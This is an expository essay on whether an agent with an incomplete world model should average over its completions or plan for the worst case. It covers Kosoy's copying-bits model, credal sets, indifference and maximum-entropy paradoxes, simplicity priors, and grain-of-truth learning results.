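# Why Not Average over the Possible Completions of an Incomplete World Model?

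## What does it mean to complete an incomplete model?

A world model is a description of the world that an agent uses to predict what it will observe and decide what to do. In the Bayesian theory of belief and decision, the model is a single probability distribution that assigns a definite probability to every event the agent could observe, and the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule with new evidence. Much of what anyone knows does not have this form. A harbour master may have excellent tide tables but no information about which ships will arrive tomorrow. An *incomplete model* represents this kind of knowledge by constraining some features of the world and leaving others, its *free features*, open.

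An agent with an incomplete model still has to act, and what it gains or loses may depend on a free feature. It can fill the gaps in every way it thinks worth considering, assign probabilities to the fillings, and choose the action that does best on average. Or it can find, for each action, the worst result that any filling allows, and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. Averaging is the orthodox Bayesian approach. The case against it is not obvious, and depends on what exactly a "filling" is.

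### The copying-bits model

A simple example comes from Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, considered an infinite sequence of bits x₁, x₂, x₃, … in which every even bit repeats the odd bit before it. In symbols, x₂ₖ = x₂ₖ₋₁ for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sequence may begin 00 11 11 00, but no pair can ever be 01 or 10. The rule leaves the odd bits entirely open: they may come from a coin, a person, or a computer program of any length. (Kosoy numbers the positions from 0, so in her paper the odd positions do the copying.)

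No single distribution expresses exactly this knowledge, because any distribution must assign a probability to x₁ = 1, which the rule leaves unspecified. Kosoy therefore identifies the incomplete model with the set M of all distributions P for which P(x₂ₖ = x₂ₖ₋₁) = 1 for all k.

The set M is convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of its members. Suppose that P and Q belong to M, and let R = λP + (1 − λ)Q for some λ between 0 and 1. To draw a sequence from R, toss a coin that lands heads with probability λ, then draw from P on heads and from Q on tails. The even bits copy the odd ones either way, and the algebra agrees:

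R(x₂ₖ = x₂ₖ₋₁) = λ · 1 + (1 − λ) · 1 = 1.

M is also closed, which means that if a sequence of distributions in M converges, its limit is in M. This is because each instance of the rule concerns only two bits, and if every distribution in the sequence gives that instance probability 1, so does the limit.

An incomplete model can constrain probabilities without making anything certain. Another of Kosoy's examples is a noisy sensor with three possible readings. With probability 0.3, it shows a reading chosen uniformly at random, regardless of the state of the world. Each reading therefore has probability at least 0.1, whatever process the sensor is measuring, and the model consists of all distributions that satisfy these three lower bounds. She describes an incomplete model as a "hybrid of probabilistic and Knightian uncertainty". *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight,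 is uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probabilities.

A *completion* of an incomplete model is one full probability distribution that belongs to the set. M has infinitely many completions, and three will be enough for most purposes:

- The odd bits are independent tosses of a fair coin. Each pair is then 00 or 11 with probability 1/2.
- The odd bits are all ones, so the whole sequence is 111111… with certainty.
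- The odd bits are the binary digits of pi, which begin 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. The sequence is then 11 11 00 00 11… with certainty.

All three give probability 1 to x₆ being equal to x₅. But the probability that x₅ is a one is 1/2 under the fair coin, 1 under all ones, and 0 under the digits of pi.

### Averaging over completions

A *Bayesian mixture* is a weighted average of complete hypotheses, with weights that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. Let the completions be P₁, P₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, … that sum to 1. Write Eᵢ[payoff] for the expected payoff of an action under Pᵢ, that is, the payoff in each possible outcome multiplied by the probability of that outcome and summed. The agent then values the action at

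Σᵢ wᵢ Eᵢ[payoff]

and takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose an agent gives weight 1/2 to the fair coin and 1/4 each to all ones and the digits of pi. Before any observation, its probability that x₁ = 1 is 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4. It then sees 11 11. To update, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the completion gave to those four bits, which is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1 for the other two, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. They become 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. If the next pair is 00, the weight of all ones falls to 0 and the weight of the digits of pi rises to 4/5. Throughout, the agent assigns probability 1 to the next even bit copying the bit before it, because every completion in the mixture does.

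Because M is convex, it contains every weighted average of its members, including the mixture. An agent that averages over completions therefore adopts one more completion rather than staying neutral among them. This completion assigns a definite probability to every free bit, and the incomplete model supplied none of those probabilities.

### Planning for the worst completion

The other way of acting is to keep the whole set. Philosophers and statisticians have long used sets of distributions to represent belief, and Isaac Levi, who defended the practice from the 1970s, called these sets *credal sets*. In current usage, as in *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025), a credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. An incomplete model is therefore the same mathematical object, interpreted as a hypothesis about the world instead of a state of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia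 of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion.

Requiring a set of distributions to be convex can add distributions that the original hypothesis rules out. For example, the hypothesis might be that the odd bits are independent tosses of one coin whose bias is either 1/4 or 3/4. Averaging the two cases equally gives each odd bit probability 1/2 of being a one, but it gives two odd bits probability (1/16 + 9/16)/2 = 5/16 of both being ones, where independence would require 1/4. The average is therefore not a sequence of independent tosses, but any convex set that contains both cases must include it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* lists this loss of independence as a puzzle for Levi's view. Adding averages to a set doesn't change a worst-case calculation,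 because the expected payoff under an average of two distributions lies between the expected payoffs under the two.

*Worst-case planning* values an action, or a whole policy (a plan that lists what to do after each possible history), at

min E_P[payoff], where P ranges over the credal set C,

and takes the action or policy for which this minimum is highest. The usual name for the rule is maximin, or minimax when one counts losses instead of payoffs. Writers on the subject often speak as if an adversary chose P after seeing the policy. That is a way of describing the calculation and carries no claim that the world is hostile. If nobody is out to harm the agent, it will typically do better than its worst-case value.

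The two rules give different results in a small example. Let U be a free feature that is either good or bad. Action A yields 0.6 in either case. Action B yields 1 if U is good and 0.1 if U is bad.

| Action | U good | U bad | Expected payoff if P(good) = p | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9p | 0.1 |

An agent that averages prefers B when 0.1 + 0.9p is greater than 0.6, or when p exceeds 5/9 (about 0.56). An agent that plans for the worst always chooses A, because the credal set includes a completion on which U is certainly bad.

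Let U be the first odd bit of the copying-bits sequence, and call it good if it is a one. An agent that completes the model with fair coins has p = 1/2, values B at 0.55, and takes A. The agent with the three-way mixture has p = 3/4, values B at 0.775, and takes B. Both accept the copying rule and neither has seen any evidence, so their values of p differ only because they chose different weights. The worst-case agent needs no weights, but as a result it ignores any hunch about U, even a well-founded one.

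The two kinds of agent disagree only about the free features. Both value a bet that pays 1 if x₂ equals x₁ at exactly 1, because that is its expected value under every distribution in M. Partial information also narrows the disagreement. If the model guarantees that U is good with probability at least *l*, the worst-case value of B rises to 0.1 + 0.9*l*, and the cautious agent also takes B once *l* passes 5/9. If the model confines the probability to the interval from 0.3 to 0.45, B is worth at most 0.505 under any completion, so every agent takes A.

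Worst-case planning is not always equivalent to planning with a single pessimistic completion, even though the example might suggest otherwise. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution yields both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. Worst-case planning yields both because the worst completion depends on the bet. A bet of 1 on red is worth 1/3, while a bet on blue is worth 0 at worst, when there are no blue marbles. A bet on "blue or yellow" is worth 2/3, while a bet on "red or yellow" is worth only 1/3 at worst, when there are no yellow marbles.

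The urn proves that the two rules differ, but it doesn't establish which of them is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pattern was less common in some experiments than its reputation suggests. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein have proposed that people who show it are applying a habit, reasonable in ordinary life, of being suspicious of anyone who offers them a bet.

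### Where the question comes from

Doubts about giving every proposition a numerical probability are much older than the term "incomplete model". John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size. The statistician I. J. Good held that most subjective probabilities can only be placed within an interval. Levi thought that an agent with a perfectly clear view of its own beliefs might still find a definite number "unwarranted and arbitrary" on its evidence. Peter Walley's 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, did much to give the field its present name, imprecise probability.

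Kosoy's 2017 paper applied the idea to forecasting an endless sequence. It contains a theorem about forecasts that come to respect every true incomplete model on a list, but its forecaster never acts. In 2020 Diffractor (the pen name of Alexander Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, extended the approach to agents that act on their surroundings and choose policies by their worst case. They called the result infra-Bayesianism. Its full version replaces credal sets with more general objects so that an agent that updates on evidence still endorses the plan it made beforehand. Credal sets are enough for an agent that fixes its whole policy in advance.

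An infra-Bayesian agent averages between incomplete models and takes the worst case within each. If it is unsure which of several models M₁, M₂, … holds, it can give them prior weights w₁, w₂, … in the ordinary way. It then values a policy at Σⱼ wⱼ min E_P[payoff], where the minimum in the j-th term is over the distributions P in Mⱼ. The dispute over averaging is therefore about whether to replace that minimum with an average.

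In 2021, Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked Kosoy why someone whose hypothesis is a convex set should depart from standard Bayesianism, when "you could just have a mixture distribution over all of that convex set". He suggested that such a mixture would do well if the truth lay inside the set and badly if it lay outside. Kosoy replied that any distribution over the set makes concrete predictions about the free bits. An agent can compute only with distributions of limited complexity, so an agent that uses a mixture is in effect certain that the free bits are no more complex than that, and it may be wrong.

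Kosoy's reply rejects part of Filan's suggestion. A mixture that an agent can compute need not do well everywhere in the set, because the set also contains worlds to which the mixture gives no weight. Filan (2022) gave an example when he raised the matter again in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Suppose an agent fills in the odd bits with fair coin tosses, but only a third of them are in fact ones. That world obeys the copying rule and so lies in M, yet the fair-coin completion gives probability zero to such a long-run frequency. Kosoy agreed, and said that a Bayesian agent generally has guarantees only for environments that match something in its prior, whereas a worst-case agent is guaranteed at least its worst-case expected payoff if the true environment lies anywhere in the convex set.

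She also mentioned a difficulty she regarded as more of a technicality. Three completions are easy to weight, but the set of all completions of the copying rule has infinitely many dimensions, and it is unclear what averaging over such a set would mean.

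## Is there a correct way to spread probability over what the model leaves out?

The difficulty arises even without infinitely many dimensions. With U, a single free feature with two values, an agent that averages still has to find a probability that U is good. If one correct rule existed for spreading probability over whatever a model leaves out, the agent could follow it, and its choice between A and B would no longer depend on an arbitrary weight. The first argument against averaging is that no such rule exists.

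### Equal probabilities for which possibilities?

The oldest candidate is the *principle of indifference*, under which an agent should give possibilities equal probability when it has no more reason to expect one than another. In the A/B decision, the agent gives good and bad a probability of 1/2 each, so B is worth 0.55 and the agent takes A.

Now suppose that U is good if a ship arrives in the harbour tomorrow, that at most one can arrive, and that the harbour master distinguishes cargo ships from passenger ships. The possibilities are a cargo ship, a passenger ship and no ship. If each has probability 1/3, the probability that U is good is 2/3, B is worth 0.7, and the agent takes B. This probability comes from dividing ships into two types, without any new information about tomorrow's traffic.

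The University of Pittsburgh course page *HPS 0628 Paradox* rejects the natural response of applying the principle only to the finest list available. Two coin tosses seem to support that response, since most people would give 1/4 to each of the four possible results instead of 1/3 to each possible number of heads. But the finer list looks required for coins because the problem starts with facts about each coin.

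The copying-bits model contains no such facts about its odd-numbered bits. For the first two, x₁ and x₃, one agent might give 1/4 to each of the sequences 00, 01, 10 and 11. Another might give 1/3 to each possible number of ones, and split the 1/3 for a single one equally between 01 and 10. Both initially give x₁ = 1 a probability of 1/2. After seeing that x₁ = 1, the first agent gives x₃ = 1 a probability of (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, and the second gives it (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. If B's payoff depends on x₃, the first agent takes A and the second takes B.

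The gap widens over longer stretches. An agent that treats all sequences of odd bits as equally probable never learns anything about later odd bits from earlier ones. An agent that treats all totals of ones as equally probable, having seen *s* ones among *n* odd bits, gives a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next odd bit is a one, a formula that goes back to Laplace. Both agents spread probability evenly, but they disagree about whether earlier bits help predict later ones.

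Quantities make matters worse, because one can go on dividing an interval for ever without reaching a finest list. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated this with a factory that makes cubes. In the version that Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, presents, the sides measure between 0 and 2 centimetres, so the volumes lie between 0 and 8 cubic centimetres. The probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 is 1/2 if the agent spreads its probability evenly over length, and 1/8 if it spreads it evenly over volume. Rinard (2014), in *The Principle of Indifference and Imprecise Probability*, uses the area of a face instead, which gives 1/4. If U is good when the side is longer than 1, the choice between A and B depends on which quantity the agent happened to measure:

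| Quantity spread evenly | P(side at most 1) | P(good) | Expected payoff of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.55 | A |
| Area of a face | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.775 | B |
| Volume | 1/8 | 7/8 | 0.8875 | B |

A cube with sides between 0 and 1 has a volume between 0 and 1, while a cube with sides between 1 and 2 has a volume between 1 and 8. Spreading probability evenly over side length therefore spreads it unevenly over volume, and vice versa, so "evenly" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the quantity.

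### Symmetry and sampling

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that many of these problems have a definite answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he took up a puzzle that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. If someone draws a line at random across a circle, what is the probability that the resulting chord is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle? The answer is 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is uniform, 1/3 if the angles at which it meets the circumference are uniform, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the circle's area.

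Jaynes observed that Bertrand's question doesn't specify the circle's size or position. He argued that if the question has a definite answer, the answer can't depend on either. If one observer looks at the circle and another looks at a smaller circle with the same centre, they face the same problem and must assign the same probabilities. The probability that the chord's midpoint lies within distance *r* of the centre must therefore be (*r*/*R*)^*q*, where *R* is the radius and *q* is some positive number. This eliminates the answer 1/3. A chord is longer than the triangle's side when its midpoint is less than *R*/2 from the centre, so the probability of a longer chord is 2^(−*q*), which is 1/2 for *q* = 1 and 1/4 for *q* = 2. Applying the same argument to a slightly shifted circle leaves only *q* = 1, so the answer is 1/2.

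Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle on the floor. The chord lengths in 128 successful tosses agreed closely with the predicted distribution. The result is good evidence about people who throw straws without much aim, and Jaynes acknowledged that a precise enough machine could produce any distribution of chords. His derivation also assumes that the problem has a definite answer.

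An agent with an incomplete model has difficulty knowing which symmetries to impose. In the cube problem, requiring invariance under a change of scale gives a density proportional to 1/length, and the probabilities are then the same whether the agent works with length or volume. But the total weight near length zero is infinite, so the agent must also choose a smallest possible side. With a minimum of 0.1, the probability of a side of at most 1 is about 0.77, and with a minimum of 0.01 it is about 0.87. In the copying-bits model, an agent might require that its probabilities stay the same when it exchanges zeros and ones or reorders the odd positions. Both of the even-handed agents above satisfy these requirements. If the agent also requires that flipping any single odd bit makes no difference, it must treat the odd bits as fair coin flips, and so it cannot learn.

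The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior (the probabilities an agent holds before seeing the evidence) that gives every event the same probability however one expresses the parameter. It is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the data change as the parameter changes. Jeffreys's rule therefore removes the conflict between length and volume, but it applies only once the agent has specified how the parameter generates data, and the cube problem includes no data.

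Even when two agents have the same data, they can choose differently because they planned to collect it differently. Suppose both model the odd bits as independent tosses of a coin with an unknown probability θ of a one, and both use the Jeffreys prior. The first agent plans to watch seven odd bits, so its prior is proportional to θ^(−1/2)(1 − θ)^(−1/2). The second plans to watch until the fourth one appears, so its prior is proportional to θ^(−1)(1 − θ)^(−1/2). Suppose both then see the same four ones and three zeros, with a one as the last bit. The probability that the next odd bit is a one is 4.5/8 = 0.5625 for the first agent and 4/7.5, or about 0.533, for the second. The threshold for B is 5/9, so the first agent takes B and the second takes A.

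### Maximum entropy and the choice of language

The maximum entropy rule seems well suited to incomplete models, because it starts from a set of distributions and selects one member. The entropy of a distribution P over finitely many outcomes is −Σ P(x) log P(x). It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally probable. A closed convex set of such distributions has exactly one member with the highest entropy, which the rule adopts as the completion. For any finite stretch of the copying-bits sequence, it selects independent fair coin flips. Its supporters can also defend it without appealing to ignorance, because it minimises the worst-case log loss of a forecast.

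As a measure of ignorance, however, maximum entropy has the same weakness as the principle of indifference. The computer scientists Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, asked for the probability that an object is colourful when one knows nothing about it. If the language contains only the word "colourful", maximum entropy gives 1/2. If the language instead contains "red", "blue" and "green" as separate properties that an object may have or lack, and "colourful" means having at least one of them, only one of the eight combinations is colourless, so the answer is 7/8.

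Adding constraints doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent knows that half of all birds fly. With "bird" and "flies" as its basic terms, maximum entropy gives an object a probability of 1/2 of being a bird. With "bird" and "flying bird", it gives 2/3. Halpern and Koller trace this to the fact that, among the completions that satisfy the constraints, the maximum entropy completion is the closest in KL divergence to a uniform distribution over the outcomes. The agent still has to choose those outcomes, and for a continuous quantity it has to choose a base measure such as length or volume.

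Halpern and Koller then proved that other inference procedures share this fault. They define an inference procedure as a rule that takes the set of distributions compatible with what the agent knows and returns a non-empty subset. The agent concludes whatever holds throughout that subset. Maximum entropy returns a single distribution, while logical entailment returns the whole set, so the agent can conclude only what holds in every completion. A procedure is *representation independent* if it gives matching answers after every faithful translation, which is one that preserves "and", "or" and "not" and neither adds nor removes logical implications between events. The procedure must work across a family of outcome spaces that includes spaces of every finite size and the product of any two spaces in the family.

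Their theorem concerns what they call objective knowledge, which is knowledge that some event is certain. Given such knowledge, any representation-independent procedure is essentially entailment. It can conclude that an event has probability 1 or 0 when this follows logically. For every other event, it can conclude only that the probability lies between 0 and 1.

In outline, the proof supposes that the procedure gives "colourful" a probability α strictly between 0 and 1. The object is then redescribed as exactly one of red, blue, green or colourless. Translating "colourful" as "red" is faithful, so "red" has probability α, and so do "blue" and "green" by the same reasoning. But translating "colourful" as "red, blue or green" is also faithful, so the three together must have probability α. Then 3α = α, which is impossible because α is greater than 0.

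The copying rule is objective knowledge because it makes every copy certain. So on any finite stretch of the sequence, no representation-independent procedure can give an odd bit a probability of 1/2, or even confine that probability to a range such as 0.2 to 0.8. The theorem doesn't cover Kosoy's noisy sensor, whose model sets lower bounds on probabilities. For knowledge of that kind, Halpern and Koller give an odd representation-independent procedure that goes beyond entailment by strengthening "at least 1/4" to "at least 1/3". They had claimed in 1995 that no such procedure existed, but withdrew the claim after Manfred Jaeger found a counterexample. To recover the result for all knowledge, they need mild assumptions about which sets the procedure accepts as input, and a stronger condition called *robustness*, which requires that the agent's conclusions stay the same when new information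 links the old vocabulary to a new one without constraining the old one. Most practical reasoning depends on treating unrelated features as independent by default, and a further theorem shows that this conflicts with representation independence.

How damaging this is depends on whether it was reasonable to want full independence of language. Halpern and Koller think the choice of language often carries real information, and they recommend requiring invariance only under translations the agent considers reasonable. But they also describe two agents that have different sensors and have not yet observed anything. It would be strange if the two disagreed about the distance to a tree just because their sensors suggest different vocabularies.

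### Simplicity and the reference machine

If some language has to be chosen, a programming language might seem the least arbitrary choice. A *simplicity prior* gives each hypothesis a weight that shrinks with the length of the shortest program that computes it, typically 2^(−K) for a program of K bits. The best-known version, due to Ray Solomonoff, gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis. It does not require a uniform distribution over a continuum, and it favours orderly completions, such as all ones or the digits of pi, over a disorderly list of the same length. However, program length has to be measured on a reference machine, which is a universal computer.

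The choice of machine does limited harm to prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that changing the machine changes the length of every shortest program by at most a constant. When the sequence of bits is computable, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the length of its shortest program, so a different machine adds at most a constant number of errors. But the constant can be large. If a machine has no program shorter than a million bits, the bound gives no useful guarantee for the first million predictions.

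For action the position is much worse. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected future reward under a universal prior over all computable environments. They showed that for any computable policy π there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow π almost regardless of what else it could achieve. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent obeys π, and that pays nothing for ever after the first disobedience. Then use the mixture

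ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

With ε = 0.1, ν has ten times the weight of ξ, or 10/11 of the total. If the agent disobeys π, its expected reward is at most 1/11, or about 0.09, because only ξ gives any reward after disobedience. The agent therefore obeys as long as its expected reward for obeying is above 0.1. Experience never changes this, because ν and ξ make identical predictions while the agent obeys. Suppose the reward is 1 for each correctly predicted bit and π gets only every third bit right. The agent will then average 1/3 forever, which is worse than guessing by coin toss.

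Leike and Hutter call the machine behind this *dogmatic prior* unnatural, and their theorem doesn't show that an ordinary simplicity prior behaves like it. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, and so do Bayesian agents in some environments where no mistake is permanent. But attempts to say what makes a machine natural have so far failed. Requiring that programs for a standard machine run on the new one with only a short translator doesn't exclude the dogmatic machine, because with ε = 0.1 the translator needs at most four bits. Requiring a short translator in the other direction as well would exclude complicated policies, but only relative to a standard machine that someone has already chosen. Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing one by looking for a stable distribution over all universal machines, based on how easily each simulates the others, and found that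 none exists.

### Does a prior need to be canonical?

A Bayesian can accept all these results and still deny that they count against averaging. On the subjective view, a prior expresses what a particular agent knows and expects, and other rational agents need not share it. A harbour master who has watched the port for twenty years has a fair idea of how often ships arrive, and dividing them into cargo and passenger ships won't change that estimate. Halpern and Koller agree that an agent with definite beliefs about where an object is can express them in Cartesian or polar coordinates without contradiction. The paradoxes arise when an agent tries to build a prior from no information, which agents rarely have to do.

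This reply also doesn't need a special category of Knightian uncertainty. Much of what people call by that name is ordinary limited knowledge in a reasoner with limited time and memory. Such a reasoner may fail to think of the true hypothesis, but it can set aside some probability for possibilities it hasn't thought of. It can then ask whether surprises would on the whole make U more or less likely to be good. If it has no idea, it can keep its estimate and expect to revise it. If it can't tell whether its degree of belief is 0.5 or 0.55, it can take a number from the middle of the range that seems reasonable. This is uncomfortable, but the agent must choose A or B anyway, and a rough estimate lets it use what it knows.

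Small errors in the estimate also often reduce the expected payoff only slightly. If the best-informed estimate of p is 0.5 and the agent uses 0.6, it takes B and loses only 0.05 in expected payoff. A numerical estimate also lets the agent decide how much expected payoff to give up for more evidence. At p = 0.5, learning U before choosing raises its expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.8, so the information is worth 0.2. I think this is a strong reply when the agent has some relevant experience.

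In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) goes further and argues that a perfectly rational agent always has precise probabilities. His argument is a variant of the Dutch book, a set of bets that shows an agent to be incoherent. Two bets offered one after the other illustrate the general idea. The first pays 15 if U is good and costs 10 if it is bad, and the second does the reverse. Together they guarantee a gain of 5. An agent that judges each bet separately by its worst case values each at −10 and declines both, so it misses the guaranteed gain. But an agent that expects both offers and plans for the worst over its whole policy accepts both, because that policy yields 5 in every case. The example is therefore an objection to deciding bet by bet, but not to worst-case planning over whole policies.

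### The case for imprecision

The philosopher John Norton objects that spreading probability evenly treats ignorance as improbability. *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) illustrates the objection with the number of words in *The Tempest*. Someone with no idea of the number who regards 20,000 lengths as equally plausible must give each a probability of 1/20,000. Learning the true length then counts as confirming something extremely improbable, although the person never had any reason to doubt it.

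This affects what the agent later infers. A theory that gives the true length a probability of 1/100 becomes 200 times more probable by Bayes' rule, because 1/100 is 200 times 1/20,000. If the agent had known less and spread its probability over 40,000 lengths, the same theory would have become 400 times more probable.

Benétreau-Dupin finds the same fault in a version of the Doomsday argument, an attempt to predict how many humans will ever live. Let N be that total and *r* a person's place in the order of births. Given N, the argument assigns every place the same probability, 1/N. For N itself it uses a common Jeffreys prior, proportional to 1/N. Bayes' rule then gives N a density of *r*/N² for all N above *r*, so N is less than 20*r* with probability 95%. This forecast for the whole species rests on one birth rank and a conventional way of expressing ignorance. Benétreau-Dupin replaces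 the single prior with a suitable infinite family of priors, which as a whole yields no prediction about N.

A subjective Bayesian can answer that nobody should adopt the 1/N prior without believing it, and the objection is indeed strongest against priors meant to represent ignorance. But this answer doesn't help an agent that has no relevant beliefs, which must either invent a single probability or keep a set of probabilities. Defenders of imprecise probability prefer the set because it is no more definite than the evidence.

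### Drawing the boundary of a credal set

An agent that keeps a set of distributions must also choose which ones belong to it. The least arbitrary set contains every distribution compatible with the evidence, but an agent that starts there can't learn. After a million odd bits that were all ones, M still contains completions on which the next odd bit is certainly a zero, so the probability of a zero still ranges from 0 to 1. Benétreau-Dupin therefore follows the statisticians who exclude such dogmatic distributions and settle for "near-ignorance".

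Rinard proved that a narrower range brings the cube problem back. James Joyce and Brian Weatherson had hoped to solve it by giving every possibility the same interval instead of the same number. Suppose the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 applies to both halves of the range of lengths and to all four quarters of the range of areas. Some distribution in the set must then give the first quarter 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for the other three quarters together, but each of them must have at least 0.1. The same contradiction arises for every interval that excludes 0 and 1. Rinard concludes that the cube problem is equally hard for precise and imprecise views and that it gives no reason to prefer either.

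With some credal sets, an agent can begin in almost total ignorance and still learn. One such set, for a coin of unknown bias, contains every prior equivalent to having seen *k* imaginary tosses, divided in any proportion between ones and zeros. Before any evidence, the probability of a one can be anything between 0 and 1. After *s* ones in *n* tosses, it lies between *s*/(*n* + *k*) and (*s* + *k*)/(*n* + *k*). But the agent has to choose *k*, and that choice can determine its action. If seven of ten odd bits have been ones, the lower limit is 7/12 (about 0.58) for *k* = 2 and 7/13 (about 0.54) for *k* = 3. The threshold for B is 5/9 (about 0.56), so the worst-case agent takes B if *k* = 2 and A if *k* = 3.

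An infra-Bayesian agent avoids part of this difficulty because the copying rule determines what M includes. But to learn anything about the odd bits, the agent must also consider models that constrain them, and the prior weights of those models are again a choice.

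## Can the true world be among the completions?

An agent's initial weights would matter less if evidence were sure to correct them. Evidence is sure to correct the weights of a Bayesian mixture provided that the prior gives the true environment a positive probability, however small. Game theorists call this positive probability a *grain of truth*, and learning theorists describe a setting that has one as *realizable*.

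### The log(1/w) bound

Suppose that a mixture ξ gives weight w to a hypothesis P. The probability that ξ gives to any finite history x is the weighted sum of the probabilities that all its hypotheses give to x. One term of that sum is wP(x) and no term is negative, so

ξ(x) ≥ w P(x).

This property is called dominance. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log P(x) + log(1/w).

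The left side is the mixture's total log loss, because the probability of a history is the product of the successive forecasts of its bits. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds P's by at most log(1/w) for every history, whatever its length.

Suppose the mixture gives 1/2 to fair coin tosses and 1/4 each to all ones and the digits of pi, and the odd bits are in fact the digits of pi. The mixture's probability for the history so far is then 3/4 after one pair, 5/8 after two and 5/16 after three, and it approaches 1/4. Its total base-2 log loss approaches but never exceeds 2 bits. Under a simplicity prior, if the true hypothesis has a program of 1,000 bits, the total loss is at most 1,000 bits.

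If P is true, the expected extra loss at each step is the KL divergence between P's forecast of the next bit and the mixture's. These divergences are never negative and add up to at most log(1/w), so they must shrink towards zero. With a grain of truth, then, a badly chosen prior delays learning but can't prevent it. The mixture's probability for the next bit is off by more than 0.1 at most 50 ln(1/w) times in expectation, which is about 69 times for w = 1/4 and about 35,000 for w = 2^(−1000).

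David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result in 1962. Their condition is *absolute continuity*: every event to which ξ gives probability zero must also have probability zero under the true distribution P. A grain of truth guarantees this, by dominance. Under the condition, the two distributions *merge*. With probability 1 under P, the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event,

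sup |P(E | history) − ξ(E | history)|, where E ranges over all events,

goes to zero as the history grows. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, notes that the result concerns forecasts with an infinite horizon. It covers whether the ones will ever stop, as well as what the next bit will be. Absolute continuity is also essentially necessary for merging, as *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves.

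### What the agent never observes

An agent that acts sees only the consequences of its own policy, and merging applies only to those consequences. Brittany Gelb's post *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out that the agent may still have false beliefs about what would have happened under a different policy.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in which these false beliefs lead an agent to play badly. Two agents play matching pennies. In each round, both show one side of a penny, and the first agent wins if the sides match, while the second wins if they differ. The first agent repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always shows heads. The second agent wins only a third of the rounds, though it could win all of them by repeating tails, tails, heads.

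Neither agent knows which game it is playing. Both have a grain of truth, and both learn to predict correctly what their own policy earns. But each has a dogmatic prior of the kind Leike and Hutter constructed, under which departing from its policy will probably end all reward forever. The second agent never tries tails, so it never collects the evidence that would correct its prior.

### The world contains the agent

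Kosoy argues that a realistic agent cannot have a grain of truth at all. The argument, which she gave in her interview with Filan, has four steps:

1. To average over its hypotheses, an agent has to work out what each of them predicts. Computing the mixture therefore takes at least as much work as computing any one hypothesis.
2. The agent computes the mixture and also chooses actions, so the agent is more complex than any of its hypotheses.
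3. The world contains the agent, so an exact model of the world has to reproduce the agent's computations along with everything else.
4. An exact model of the world is therefore more complex than any of the agent's hypotheses, and so isn't among them.

Adding more complex hypotheses doesn't help, because it makes the agent more complex too. This is why Kosoy says Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" in a simple world.

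Solomonoff's mixture of all computable hypotheses has the same problem at a higher level. Running it requires a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any program will stop. As Diffractor and Vanessa observe, no hypothesis in the mixture contains such a device, so none describes a world in which someone is running Solomonoff's method.

The true world can be one of the completions and still have zero weight in the agent's prior, for example when the world reacts to the agent's forecasts. Suppose a device reads the agent's forecast of each odd bit, sets the bit to whichever value the agent considers less likely (zero in a tie), and then copies it to the next even bit. The sequence obeys the copying rule, so it belongs to M, the set of all completions of that rule. The agent incurs at least 1 bit of log loss on every pair, while a hypothesis that predicted the sequence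 exactly would incur none. If the agent's prior gave that hypothesis positive weight w, the agent's total loss could never exceed log₂(1/w). But the loss grows without limit, so the weight must be zero. Such a device exists for every forecaster, whatever its prior.

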